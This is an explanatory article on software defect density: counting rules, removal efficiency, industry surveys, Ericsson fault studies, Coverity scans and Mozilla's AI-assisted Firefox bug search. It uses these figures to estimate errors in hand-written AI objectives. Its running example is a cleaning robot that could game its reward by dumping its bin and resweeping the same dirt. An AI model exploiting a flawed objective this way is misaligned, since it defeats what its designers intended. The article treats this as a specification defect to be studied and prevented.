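# Software defect density: published figures, defects left after testing, and what they imply for hand-written AI objectives

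## What defect density measures

Defect density is the number of errors found in a program divided by the program's size, usually measured in thousands of lines of source code (KLOC). It is the most common way to quantify how many errors remain in software after competent people have written, reviewed and tested it. It is also relevant to the objectives that people write by hand for AI systems. A reward function or a written rule of behaviour is much like a program, but often shorter and less tested, so the error rates of careful software teams give a first estimate of how many errors it is likely to contain. The quality of that estimate depends on what is counted in those rates.

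### Defects, failures and objectives

A defect, also called a fault or a bug, is an error in a program or its specification that can make a system behave wrongly under some conditions. A failure is an instance of a running system behaving wrongly. One defect may cause thousands of failures or none, because it has an effect only when the program receives inputs that trigger it. A residual defect is one that is still in the program after testing and release, whether or not anybody has found it. Published work does not always use these terms in this way. *Software Metrics Programs*, a guide from Queen Mary University of London, uses "defect" to cover both faults and failures, and calls a density calculated from the mixture almost meaningless.

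A hand-written AI objective is a text that people author to state what an AI system should achieve: a reward function, a logical formula, a grader (a program or test suite that scores the system's output) or a written specification of behaviour. The reward function is the plainest case. It is a piece of code that returns a number after each action, and training adjusts the system so that it collects higher totals. Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot agree to reward it for the dirt it picks up and to take off ten points when it hits furniture, and a programmer writes this:

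```
def reward(step):
    r = step.dirt_picked_up
    if step.hit_furniture:
        r = r + 10
    return r
```

These five lines have two defects. The first is a conformance error, which means the program departs from its written specification. The plus sign in the fourth line should be a minus, so the robot gains ten points from every collision. Anyone who compares the program with the specification can find this error. The second is a specification error. The designers wanted a clean floor but chose to reward picking up dirt, so the robot can keep earning points by emptying its bin onto the floor and sweeping up the same dirt again. This defect would remain even if the code implemented the specification perfectly.

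Defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC) is a poor measure for very short texts, since two defects in five lines make 400 per KLOC. For spreadsheets, O'Beirne (2008), in *Facing the Facts*, instead divides defects by the number of unique formulas. A consulting firm reviewed 30 financial models and found an average of 151 issues in 2,182 formulas, or about 7 per hundred.

### Counting rules

Defect density is the number of known defects divided by the size of the program. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, from Queen Mary, points out that size is a property of the program, but the number of known defects is a property of the testing or operation that revealed them. A high density can therefore be evidence of severe testing as much as of poor code. A low density is also ambiguous. Bugayenko's lecture slides, *Defects Density*, quote a 1988 guide from the engineering body IEEE,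 which says that a low value may come from a good product or from a bad process. Firms still use the measure. The main alternative, mean time to failure, requires an accurate time for every failure, which is hard to record, and a defect count also helps a firm budget for maintenance, according to a textbook chapter on InformIT.

Firms and researchers count different defects. Some count only failures that occur after release, some count every known fault, and some count faults found after a fixed point such as the end of unit testing (the testing of single components). Density also depends on the severity and type of defect counted. In *Software Quality Metrics*, Capers Jones (2012) models a program of 50,000 Java statements that reaches customers with 115 defects, of which 22 are of high severity and 10 are security flaws. Its density per thousand statements is 2.3 for all defects, 0.44 for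 high-severity defects, and 0.2 for security flaws. Many reports also describe something other than a defect. Shape of Code's *Fault density* (2017), a post by the software researcher Derek M. Jones, cites a study of open-source bug trackers in which 46% of the reported faults were something else, such as enhancement requests. A post on the site of ACCU, a programmers' association, gives 42.6% for one such study.

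When counting starts and stops can matter more than any of this. *Metrics Definitions*, a set of lecture slides, says that comparing two defect counts requires knowing when in development the counting began. In *Algorithm-driven Development*, Jawish, Evrard and colleagues (2026) followed a 22,444-line product at Dassault Systèmes over four years. In-house testing found 110 defects, or 4.90 per KLOC, and only 2 more were found after release, or 0.089 per KLOC, a 55-fold difference in defect density for the same program. Jawish and colleagues say that the two kinds of figure quantify different risks and are not interchangeable, and that a rate based on two defects is a description rather than a robust estimate.

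A defect count from testing is not a good guide to the count after release. *Software Metrics Programs* describes a large telecommunications system in which about 80% of the pre-release faults were in modules that had no faults after release. The post-release count also depends on when counting stops. Capers Jones reports that customers find only about a fifth as many defects in the first 30 days of use as in the first 90.

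Defect density also depends on how size is measured. *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (2012) notes that a line of code can mean any line in the file or only one that causes a compiler to generate instructions. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* reports that such rules can change the count by up to a factor of five within a single programming language. Programs also change from release to release. *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (2015) mentions an overview study that divided the defects of all releases by the size of the last one, and another study that divided by "churned" lines, those that programmers had changed. Apache DevLake, a tool that collects data from code repositories and issue trackers, divides bugs by the lines added plus the lines deleted in a chosen period. Deleted code complicates any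 of these rules. Derek Jones would leave out the defects that disappeared with it, but that requires identifying which reports they were.

Measuring defects per line of code also favors languages that need more lines to do the same work. Capers Jones imagines one application written in 2,000 lines of C and again in 1,000 lines of Java. Each version has 35 defects from requirements, design, documents and faulty repairs. Coding adds 30 defects in C and 15 in Java, for totals of 65 and 50. The C version has more defects but a lower density, at 32.5 per KLOC against 50 for Java. Jones prefers to measure size in function points, which Allan Albrecht and colleagues developed at IBM in the 1970s and which are based on what a program does for its users. Both versions do the same work, so they have the same number of function points, and C now has the higher density, at 3.25 defects per function point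 against 2.50 for Java. The example is hypothetical, and Jones is a committed advocate of function points who sells analysis based on them, but the distortion is real. It matters less when the programs being compared are in the same language.

A system-wide average can also hide large differences between subsystems. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* describes a commercial system of 1.7 million lines with 481 user-reported faults in a year, or around 0.3 per KLOC. Eighty of those faults were in the smallest subsystem, which had 4,000 lines and a density of 20 per KLOC.

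A hypothetical program shows how the rules combine. It has 100,000 lines, 25,000 of them new or changed in the latest release. Testers find 150 defects in that release, and customers report 50 more in the first year, 20 of them severe.

| Counting rule | Defects | Size in KLOC | Defects per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and first year, all lines | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| First year only, all lines | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
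| First year only, severe defects, all lines | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| First year only, changed lines | 50 | 25 | 2.0 |

The highest density is ten times the lowest, even though the program is the same. The two values of 2.0 match by coincidence. Someone who wanted the program to look worse could divide all 200 defects by the changed lines and get 8.0.

### The removal chain

Programmers put defects in, and a series of reviews and tests takes most of them out. If each step catches a share *e* of the defects that reach it, then a share 1 − *e* passes through, and the residual density is the inserted density times the product of those remainders:

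residual density = inserted density × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

If code starts with 50 defects per KLOC and goes through three steps that catch 60%, 70% and 80% of the remaining defects, 20 per KLOC are left after the first step, 6 after the second and 1.2 after the third. The three steps together remove 97.6% of the defects. Defect removal efficiency is this percentage, measured against all the defects that eventually become known.

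Engineers use the formula in practice. In *A COQUALMO-based Case Study and Derived Decision Support Scheme*, Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues describe a prediction model that applies it separately to defects from requirements, design and coding. The model includes three removal steps (automated analysis, peer review and testing) and a correction factor from historical data. Its shares came from a two-round survey of experts, so its predictions depend partly on their judgement.

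The product form explains why testing alone rarely gives very low densities. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Capers Jones (2011) says that unit testing catches about 40% of defects on average, and that formal code inspections, in which colleagues read the code by a set procedure, catch 85%. At 40% per round, testing would need eight rounds to remove more defects than the three steps above. In his *Software Quality Metrics*, Jones works through an example in which seven kinds of test reduce 1,000 defects to 134. When automated analysis and inspection come first, and the tests improve a little as a result, 5 remain.

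The formula underestimates the defects that remain, partly because repairs introduce new ones. If a fraction *b* of repairs each introduce a new defect, the share of defects left after each step rises from 1 − *e* to 1 − *e*(1 − *b*). With the 7% that Capers Jones assumes for an ordinary project, the chain above leaves almost 2.0 defects per KLOC, compared with 1.2 under the simple formula.

The other problem is that some defects can't be found by any of the steps. Suppose this is true of 5 of the 50. The steps reduce the other 45 to about 1.1, all 5 remain, and the residual density is 6.1, five times the textbook answer. The Dassault product had two small examples. The team derived its acceptance tests from flowcharts it had drawn of the required behaviour, and Jawish and colleagues traced both of the defects that appeared after release to situations missing from the flowcharts. One was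 a rare condition the modellers had overlooked, and the other was a configuration problem that the test environment could not reproduce. Any test based on the designers' agreement would miss the cleaning robot's second defect in the same way.

Nobody observes the inserted density directly either, so developers treat the defects that they and their customers have found as the total, or estimate the rest statistically. If developers find 95 defects and customers report 5 in the first 90 days, the removal efficiency is 95%. On Capers Jones's figures, customers would have reported only one of those five by day 30, so the efficiency measured then would be 99%.

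### The objection about usage

Derek Jones argues, on a mailing list for system-safety engineers and in *Analysis of some Work Breakdown Structure projects* (2021), that defects per KLOC mean nothing without data on usage. Reported defects depend on how much of a program people exercise, so a program with millions of users may have a great many, while one with no users has none. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* reports that several Hewlett-Packard systems with zero defects after release had never been used. O'Beirne passes on a related observation from Capers Jones that people avoid very buggy software, so it can receive fewer reports than its number of defects would suggest.

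Most failures are rare, which makes the problem worse. Ed Adams of IBM studied nine large systems over many years of operation. According to *Software Metrics Programs*, about 34% of the known residual faults in each system caused failures with a mean time to occurrence of more than 5,000 years, so perhaps one user in many thousands ever saw such a failure. Fewer than 2% of the faults caused the frequent failures. A small group of users could therefore run a program for years and report almost none of the defects that a larger group would find.

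Martyn, another subscriber to the list, replied correctly that usage after release is irrelevant to a different count, the number of defects that developers insert and then find during development. Derek Jones answered that finding a defect always takes some form of use, and that this count leaves out effort, since anyone can get zero defects per KLOC by not looking for any. Martyn had mentioned a review of the engine-control software for Chinook helicopters, in which the reviewers found 486 anomalies in 18% of the code and then stopped. Jones wanted to know how long each anomaly had taken to find.

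Defect density is meaningful when a firm compares its own releases under fixed rules and with similar customers. The objection that it is meaningless holds for comparisons between firms, and it also applies to removal efficiency. Krishnan, in *Enhancing Defect Removal Efficiency Using Adoption Rate for Released Products*, notes that the standard calculation ignores both the number of customers and the time a product has been on the market. Anyone publishing a figure should therefore report how much opportunity there was to find defects. For released software, that means how many people ran it, for how long and on how varied a range of inputs. For a count made during development, it means the hours of review and testing behind it. Without this information, a low density is equally consistent with care and neglect.

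The variety of use matters as much as the amount in revealing defects. Training may call the cleaning robot's reward function millions of times, but if the simulated robot cannot open its bin, the error about emptying it will never appear.

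## Surveys of delivered software across industry

In published surveys, a typical delivered program has a few known defects per KLOC, though the figure varies very widely. The surveys count different defects over different periods, so their averages can't be compared directly. They also describe code that people wrote without language models, because the papers in the main academic survey had all appeared by 2011 and the benchmark data come from a 2018 release.

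### Densities in the research literature

Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012), in *An Overview of Software Defect Density*, collected post-release densities for 109 projects from 19 papers. The mean was 7.47 defects per KLOC, the median 4.3 and the standard deviation 7.99. Shah's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality* (2014), describes the method. The three researchers went through 3,774 papers and kept those that gave a post-release density or the data to calculate one. For each project, they divided the total number of defects recorded since the first release by the program's size at the end of the period. The papers stated the density for 46% of the projects. The researchers calculated it from defect counts and code sizes for another 45%, and extrapolated it from averages for the remaining 9%.

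The densities range from 0.05 to nearly 50 defects per KLOC, a factor of about a thousand. Most projects have fairly low densities, and a few very high ones raise the mean, so the median better represents the typical project. The densities don't fit a bell curve, since one with this mean and standard deviation would give about one project in six a negative defect density. The researchers discarded one outlier with 120 defects per KLOC. Including it would raise the mean to about 8.5 and the standard deviation to about 13.4 but hardly change the median.

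The densities differ by size, type of development and language:

| Group | Projects | Mean per KLOC | Median per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 KLOC | 88 | 8.63 | 5.3 |
| 400 KLOC to 2 million lines | 15 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Above 2 million lines | 5 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Closed source | 77 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Open source | 32 | 4.66 | 2.75 |
| C | 43 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Java | 45 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| C++ | 11 | 8.73 | 1.3 |

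The largest differences are between size groups. Shah fitted a regression line to the logarithms of size and density. On that line, a program ten times as large has a defect density about 54% lower, although size explains only 22% of the variation. He suggests, as a hypothesis for others to check, that large projects spend heavily on testing while small ones often neglect it. Another possible explanation is that people never run much of the code in a very large program, and so report fewer defects per line. The survey can't separate these two explanations, and its lowest average comes from only five projects.

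The difference in defect density between closed and open source projects may partly overlap with the difference between C and Java, because 39 of the 43 C projects were closed source, while more than half of the Java projects were open source. Shah attributes the open-source result to small projects making up a larger share of the closed-source group, but the shares are similar, at 82% for closed source and 78% for open source. He reports a p-value below 0.001 for this difference in size. A chi-squared test on the counts in his table gives about 0.3, so the explanation has little support.

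Shah also concludes that a project's age is not a factor, though defect density rises by 0.59 defects per KLOC with each year between releases in his regression. His method would produce some rise by itself because it counts defects cumulatively from the first release.

Shah notes that nearly all the papers leave out how they measured size, and few describe how they decided what to count as a defect. He also expects publication bias to favour projects with low densities. If he is right, the true median for delivered software is above 4.3. However, bug reports that describe something other than a defect inflate the measured densities, and neither effect can be estimated from the survey. Shah defends the survey by arguing that imprecise data are better than intuition.

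A reward function or a grader is usually much shorter than the programs in this survey, and closer in length to a single module. In a separate set of 55 projects, Shah found the highest defect densities in the shortest modules. Open-source modules of up to 283 lines averaged 33.2 defects per KLOC, and closed-source modules of up to 132 lines averaged 5.6. The longest modules averaged about 0.6 in both groups. Arithmetic may explain part of this pattern, since one defect in a 20-line module is 50 per KLOC. Researchers disagree about whether the rest is real. Shah's review of earlier work includes a study in which density rose significantly below 70 lines, an objection by Rosenberg that such patterns are misleading, and several studies that found no clear relation. It would be unsafe to apply either the 33.2 figure or the low density of a large system to a short objective.

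### Capers Jones's averages

Capers Jones gives approximate US averages for more than 13,000 projects, divided by where the defects came from. He calls the total number of defects that enter a project its "defect potential" and measures it per function point:

| Origin | Delivered per function point | Defect potential per function point | Removed before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 0.23 | 1.00 | 77% |
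| Design | 0.19 | 1.25 | 85% |
| Faulty repairs | 0.12 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Documents | 0.12 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Coding | 0.09 | 1.75 | 95% |
| All origins | 0.75 | 5.00 | 85% |

Coding contributes 35% of the defects that enter a project but only 12% of those that reach customers, because developers remove coding errors effectively. Requirements and design together contribute 56% of the delivered defects. This matters for AI objectives because the cleaning robot's second defect was a mistake about what the designers needed, the kind that survives most often in Jones's data. Projects also vary widely around the averages. Jones reports about 2 defects per function point at the low end for small projects and about 7 at the high end for large ones, with removal efficiencies from below 80% to about 99%.

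The origin of these numbers is unclear. Michael Bolton, who writes about software testing, bought three of Jones's books to find out where the defect potentials came from, and reports in DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* that their definition had changed. In a 1997 book, the potential was the sum of all defects found during development and use. In the 2008 edition, it was the "probable number" of defects, and Bolton could find no model that produced the probability. He also compared Jones's conference slides from 2000, 2002, 2005, 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2013. The tables of US averages were identical, even though many of the talks were titled as the state of the art in that year. The 1.25 design defects per function point from the 2002 slide appear again in the table above, which Jones dates to about 2011.

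A reader of Bolton's post suggested, more charitably, that Jones had made the slide once and never updated it. Bolton replied that the titles and copyright dates presented the data as current. If the reader was right, the figures may be sound averages from before 2000, when programmers used different languages and tools, but that would not justify using them to describe software in 2011.

Capers Jones acknowledges a bias toward companies with high-quality software. Bolton quotes him as writing that very few companies track defects precisely enough through the whole life of a product, and that those with such data, such as IBM and Motorola, are among the best for quality. Jones writes elsewhere that companies that do not measure defect removal efficiency are usually well below 85%. If most companies do not measure it and most of those are well below 85%, then 85% is too high for a national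 average. With 5 defects per function point, a fall in efficiency from 85% to 80% raises the number of delivered defects per function point by a third, from 0.75 to 1.00.

Jones's worked examples need checking too. One follows 5,000 defects through four rounds of testing and ends with 613 delivered. Faulty repairs add new defects after each round, but Jones subtracts them at three of the four steps and leaves them out at the other. Adding them at his own percentages gives about 835. Subtracting them is a sign error like the one in the cleaning robot's reward function, and it makes the process look better than it is. The example is hypothetical, so the error does not show that his averages are wrong, but it is a reason to treat the published tables with care.

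Even if the averages are right, they do not convert cleanly to defects per KLOC, because the number of statements in a function point depends on the programming language. Capers Jones treats 1,000 function points as 50,000 Java statements, or 50 per function point. His 2004 article on large projects treats 10,000 function points as roughly 1,250,000 C statements, or about 125 per function point. At these ratios, 0.75 delivered defects per function point is 15 per thousand Java statements or about 6 per thousand C statements. Consultants call this conversion "backfiring". Their ratios differ from vendor to vendor, and the function point associations do not endorse the method.

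The result depends even more on which types of defect are counted. Most of Jones's delivered defects did not begin as coding errors, and many counts per KLOC leave out errors in documents or requirements. If only coding defects are counted, his average becomes 1.8 per thousand statements of Java or 0.7 per thousand of C. The same published average can therefore give densities from 0.7 to 15, depending on the language and the types of defect included.

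### Benchmark projects and training exercises

The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG) keeps a repository of project data in which researchers can examine individual records. López-Martín (2019), in *Software Defect Density Analysis*, used the 2018 release, which contains 8,261 projects. Only 1,035 of them include the number of delivered defects, and 510 remained after he removed projects with doubtful data or incompatible size measures. ISBSG counts defects per 1,000 function points that appear in the first month of use. The median was 12.5 for new programs and 22 for enhancements of existing ones.

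López-Martín found a higher median defect density for enhancements than for new software in all seven combinations of computing platform and language generation compared. On mainframes with third-generation languages such as COBOL or C, the medians were 30 for enhancements and 10 for new software. Only three of the seven differences were statistically significant, though some of the groups had as few as ten projects. The result suggests that defect densities for new programs are a poor guide to what to expect when revising existing software.

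ISBSG's medians are far below Jones's average, which is equivalent to 750 delivered defects per 1,000 function points. Part of the difference comes from the counting period, since Jones counts customer reports for 90 days. If customers reported only a fifth of those defects in the first 30 days, his average would fall to 150, still roughly 7 to 12 times the ISBSG medians. Jones also uses a mean, which a few bad projects can raise, and includes errors in documents. The ISBSG figures cover only projects that firms chose to submit, and only the minority of those that recorded defects. These differences could explain the remaining gap, but no published calculation separates their effects. The ISBSG medians are easier to check, so they are the better evidence about the first month of use. At 50 and 125 statements per function point, they correspond to about 0.1 to 0.4 defects per KLOC.

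A month can be too short a period for counting defects. On DevelopSense, Bolton describes a client whose managers counted escaped defects for six months after each release. The client's customers were large corporations that took about a year to begin pilot use and up to two years to install the software everywhere. Many bug reports then arrived, long after the managers had stopped counting. The defect density measured in this product's first month would have been close to zero regardless of its quality.

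Watts Humphrey of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University analysed a much larger set of programs. Martyn (2021), on the system-safety mailing list, says the set contained more than 8,000 programs by 810 industrial developers, and cites Humphrey's collected columns, *The Watts New?* (Humphrey 2009). The programs were exercises from a training course. Rod (2021), who took the course in 2004 and later taught it, says each developer wrote about ten fairly small programs alone. The data therefore do not show the effects of teamwork or scale, and Rod doubts that they are significant for industrial software.

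Humphrey's densities are based on defects that developers found during development. A developer who finds and fixes 60 defects in a thousand lines has a density of 60, even if the finished program contains none. As Martyn says, such data do not give the density of the delivered code. Derek Jones's objection about search effort also applies here, and he proposed renaming the column in Humphrey's table "average detected defects per KLOC". The exercises still resemble hand-written AI objectives more closely than the software in the other surveys does, since a reward function is often a short program by one person. They can help to estimate how many errors such a person makes at first, but estimating how many remain would also require a separate estimate of how many are removed.

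### Ericsson's telephone exchanges

Unlike an industry survey, a study within one company can follow the same modules from testing into use. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) examined two releases of a large Ericsson switching system. The samples contained 140 modules with 1,669 faults and 246 modules with 3,646 faults. Testing before release found about ten times as many faults as a year of operation did.

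The faults were concentrated in a few modules. About 60% of the faults found before release were in 20% of the modules, according to *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013), which compares the original results with two later studies. These modules made up only 30% of the code, so their size alone does not explain the concentration. Faults found after release were even more concentrated, with 10% of the modules containing all of them in the earlier release and 80% in the later one.

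The most surprising result was that modules with many faults before release had few afterwards, and vice versa. In the two releases, 93% and 77% of the pre-release faults were in modules that had no faults after release. A manager who used the test results to identify the riskiest modules would have chosen almost exactly the wrong ones. Fenton and Ohlsson warned that this has serious consequences for using fault density to measure quality.

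Two replications contradict the prediction result. Andersson and Runeson studied three telecommunications projects in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied five more releases of Ericsson software. Both confirmed that a small share of modules contains most of the faults. But the share of pre-release faults in modules with no later faults was much smaller:

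| Study | Projects or releases | Pre-release faults in modules with none after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 2 | 93%, 77% |
| Andersson and Runeson | 3 | 36%, 29%, 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 5 | 26%, 10%, 3%, 25%, 2% |

In the second replication, modules with more faults before release tended to have more afterwards, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.88. The three studies define "after release" differently, which weakens the comparison. Fenton and Ohlsson counted faults from site tests, in which the software runs in a telephone network, and from the first year of operation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had only the faults from site tests. They argue that faults from operation could only strengthen their result, since any further fault would reduce the number of modules with none. This is correct for the percentages in the table, but the correlations might not remain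 as high if faults from operation were included.

Differences in testing effort could produce either pattern. Suppose two modules start with 20 defects each, and testers work hard on one and find 18 but find only 5 in the other. The first module looks much worse at release, but it has 2 defects left and the second has 15. If instead one module starts with 40 defects and the other with 10, and testers find half of the defects in each, the module with more defects found before release also has more afterwards. None of these three studies had data on testing effort per module. Galinac Grbac and colleagues mention that Wu and others investigated a project in which 94.4% of the faults found in use were in modules that had not seemed fault-prone in testing. The same developers' next project, with the same tools, did not repeat the pattern, and Wu and others attributed the difference to uneven effort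 in review and testing.

Module size was little help in finding the faulty modules. Galinac Grbac and colleagues report correlations of only 0.06 to 0.37 between a module's length and its total faults in the newer releases. Length correlated slightly negatively with pre-release density (−0.10 to −0.19). That relationship is much weaker than in Shah's module data, although many of the Ericsson modules had thousands of lines. Across all three studies, fault densities stayed within the same order of magnitude from release to release. A company's past density is therefore a reasonable first guess for its next product, even if it doesn't help identify which modules will fail.

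### Rules of thumb

Engineers often quote a single range instead of a survey, and one of the best known is 1 to 25 errors per KLOC for delivered software. Shah takes it from an earlier work, where it describes industry experience, and finds that 89 of his 109 projects, or 82%, fall within it. That share is less impressive than it sounds, because the top of the range is 25 times the bottom. The range also doesn't specify what counts as an error or how long users had to find it. It fairly describes the published densities, but it can't be used to estimate the density of a particular program.

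Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, an article on a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, gives 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines as a rule of thumb in software engineering. His only reference for it is Mohagheghi, Conradi and colleagues (2004), who studied how reuse affects defects and stability and did not survey the industry. They found lower defect densities in reused components than in newly written ones. Their paper is also one of the 19 in the survey by Shah and colleagues, so Heiser's figure and that survey are not independent. The survey's median was 4.3, above the top of Heiser's range.

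Heiser applies the rule to mainstream operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines, and concludes that they contain thousands of faults. For a system of 20 million lines, 1 to 3 per KLOC gives 20,000 to 60,000 faults, while the average of 0.38 for the largest programs in Shah's survey gives 7,600. Either estimate supports the conclusion, which depends only on the order of magnitude. The rule is unsafe for more exact estimates. For example, the small, recent Dassault Systèmes product from the previous section had 0.089 known defects per KLOC after release, less than a tenth of Heiser's lower figure.

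The figures in this section differ in what they count as follows:

| Figure | Defects counted | Counting period |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues: median 4.3 and mean 7.47 per KLOC | Known post-release defects, as each of 19 papers defined them | From first release to the end of each study |
| Jones: 0.75 per function point | Delivered defects from all origins, including requirements and documents | Development plus 90 days of customer reports |
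| López-Martín: medians of 12.5 (new) and 22 (enhancement) per 1,000 function points | Delivered defects in projects submitted to ISBSG | First month of use |
| Humphrey: defects per KLOC for 810 developers | Defects that developers found in their own training exercises | Development only |
| Fenton and Ohlsson: 1,669 and 3,646 faults | Faults in sampled modules of two Ericsson releases | Testing and the first year of operation |
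| Rule of thumb: 1 to 25 per KLOC | Errors in delivered software, without a stated definition | Not stated |
| Heiser: 1 to 3 per KLOC | Bugs, with one study of software reuse as the reference | Not stated |

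## Released code searched again with new tools

The densities in the surveys depend on how much people tested and used each program. Another kind of study partly avoids this problem. Researchers take code that developers have already tested, released and used, search it with a method that did not exist at the time, and count the confirmed defects that the earlier testing and use missed. This count is a lower bound on the residual defects, because the new method will miss some too.

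Suppose users of a 100,000-line program have reported 50 defects, or 0.5 per KLOC. A new tool then produces 40 reports, of which developers reject 10 as false alarms and recognise 5 as already known. The remaining 25 raise the density of known defects to 0.75 per KLOC, although the program has not changed. They count as misses by the original testers only if they were in the code at release. Capture–recapture methods can use the 5 duplicates, which are the overlap between the two searches, to estimate how many defects both missed.

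### Static analysis of Linux

Static analysis was the first such method applied to large programs. A static analyser examines source code without running it and lists places that break a general rule, such as never using a pointer that may be null. In 2001, Chou and colleagues applied one to Linux versions 1.0 to 2.4.1. They found up to seven times as many faults of certain kinds in the drivers (the code that operates hardware devices) as in other parts of the kernel.

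In *Faults in Linux* (2011), Palix and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.33, released between late 2003 and early 2010. Over that period, the kernel more than doubled in size, while the number of faults per line fell. Drivers still contained the most faults, but their fault rate had fallen below that of the file systems and the processor-specific code. When a program doubles in size, its total number of faults falls only if the number per line falls by more than half.

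Applying the same rules to every version avoids the changing definitions that make the surveys hard to compare, but the results cover only the kinds of fault the rules describe. Linux developers also began working with static-analysis researchers at Stanford University in the early 2000s and have fixed many of the defects that such tools report. The lower fault rate may therefore partly reflect the removal of easily detected faults, and it is weak evidence about faults that are harder to detect.

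### Coverity's densities

The Stanford project became Coverity Scan, a service that has offered free static analysis to open source developers since 2006. Its annual reports compared open source code with code from the company's commercial customers:

| Year and languages | Open source, defects per KLOC | Proprietary, defects per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 2013, C and C++ only | 0.59 | 0.72 |
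| 2013, C, C++, Java and C# | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 2014, C, C++, Java and C# | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The 2012 figures come from SecurityWeek. The 2013 figures for C and C++ come from Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) and TechCentral.ie's *Open source trounces proprietary software for code defects*. The other two rows are from Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015). Coverity called 1.0 the accepted industry standard for good software, and all of these averages meet that standard.

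The differences between the rows are less reliable than the general level. Synopsys, which bought Coverity in 2014, wrote that both kinds of software had improved since the previous year, but the improvements of 0.05 and 0.01 defects per KLOC were smaller than the margin of 0.09 either way that the same report gives for its averages. The commercial sample had also grown from 700 million lines to 9.1 billion, so most of the code in the later average was not in the earlier one. In 2012, proprietary programs had a lower defect density than open source above a million lines, but a year later open source had the lower density at every size.

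The ranking can also reverse depending on the type of defect. For web security flaws on the widely used OWASP Top 10 list, the 2014 report gives 8.61 per 100,000 lines of open source code and 0.56 for commercial code. The open source rate was 15 times higher, even though open source did better on the overall measure, but the OWASP comparison includes only projects that had at least one such flaw.

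Coverity's averages are far below the median of 4.3 in the survey by Shah and colleagues, mainly because an analyser reports only the patterns it has rules for. In Linux, those patterns included uninitialised variables, memory corruption, resource leaks, null pointers and integer arithmetic errors. New rules raise the count for old code. After the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, Coverity updated its tools, and OpenSSL's developers used the new results to look for similar errors elsewhere in their code.

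Some analyser warnings also don't correspond to defects that users will notice. The analyser may be wrong, for example because it has no access to the source code of a library that the program calls. Tim Hudson, a co-founder of the OpenSSL project, told Synopsys that his team had run into false positives and that its code was challenging for such tools. If a fifth of the warnings were false, the 2014 open source average would fall from 0.61 to 0.49. Other warnings identify real faults that are harmless in practice because the faulty line runs only under conditions that never occur. Analysers can also miss defects. One of this kind would report neither of the defects in the cleaning robot's reward function, because adding ten points is valid code.

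Coverity's figures also come only partly from re-examining released code. Developers who use the service scan their code as they write it, and Synopsys advises them to fix new defects first and work through the old ones gradually. The published density therefore covers both code with an untouched backlog of defects and code that the same tool has already helped to clean.

### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla's search of the Firefox browser matches the design more closely. Firefox was more than two decades old and had gone through static analysis, regular security reviews and extensive fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something crashes. Mozilla's early attempts with the language models GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false positives to be practical.

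In early 2026, a security team at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's JavaScript engine and then much of the rest of the browser. The search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*. Twenty-two were security flaws that received a CVE, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. The other 90 or so were crashes, logic errors and other faults with no direct effect on security. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* notes that some of these overlapped with what fuzzing usually finds, but others were kinds of logic error that fuzzers had not found before. Most of the fixes shipped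 in Firefox 148 on 24 February.

Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure and later ran it with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the fullest account. Each copy of the system ran on a separate virtual machine with one target file. Mozilla essentially told the model that the file contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. Engineers then removed duplicates, rated the severity of the remaining findings, and wrote and tested fixes.

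The test cases kept false alarms rare. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, says in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) that the system is reliable as long as it has a clearly defined success condition. For memory errors, the condition was simply that a standard checking tool detected an error when the test case ran. Grinstead counted fewer than 15 false positives in total. With 271 confirmed bugs, that is a rate below 5%, although it leaves out the guesses that the system discarded before any engineer saw them. Few hand-written AI objectives have such a clear success condition. For example, the specification error in the cleaning robot's reward function causes no memory error for a tool to detect.

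Firefox 150, released in April, fixed the 271 bugs. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. These ratings are predictions based on the type of error, because Mozilla does not generally check whether an attacker could use a bug. One bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser. The reports Mozilla made public include a 15-year-old bug in the code for an HTML element and one in the code for transforming XML documents that users, reviewers and automated tests had missed for 20 years.

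Over the whole month Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, from these sources:

| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same system with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |

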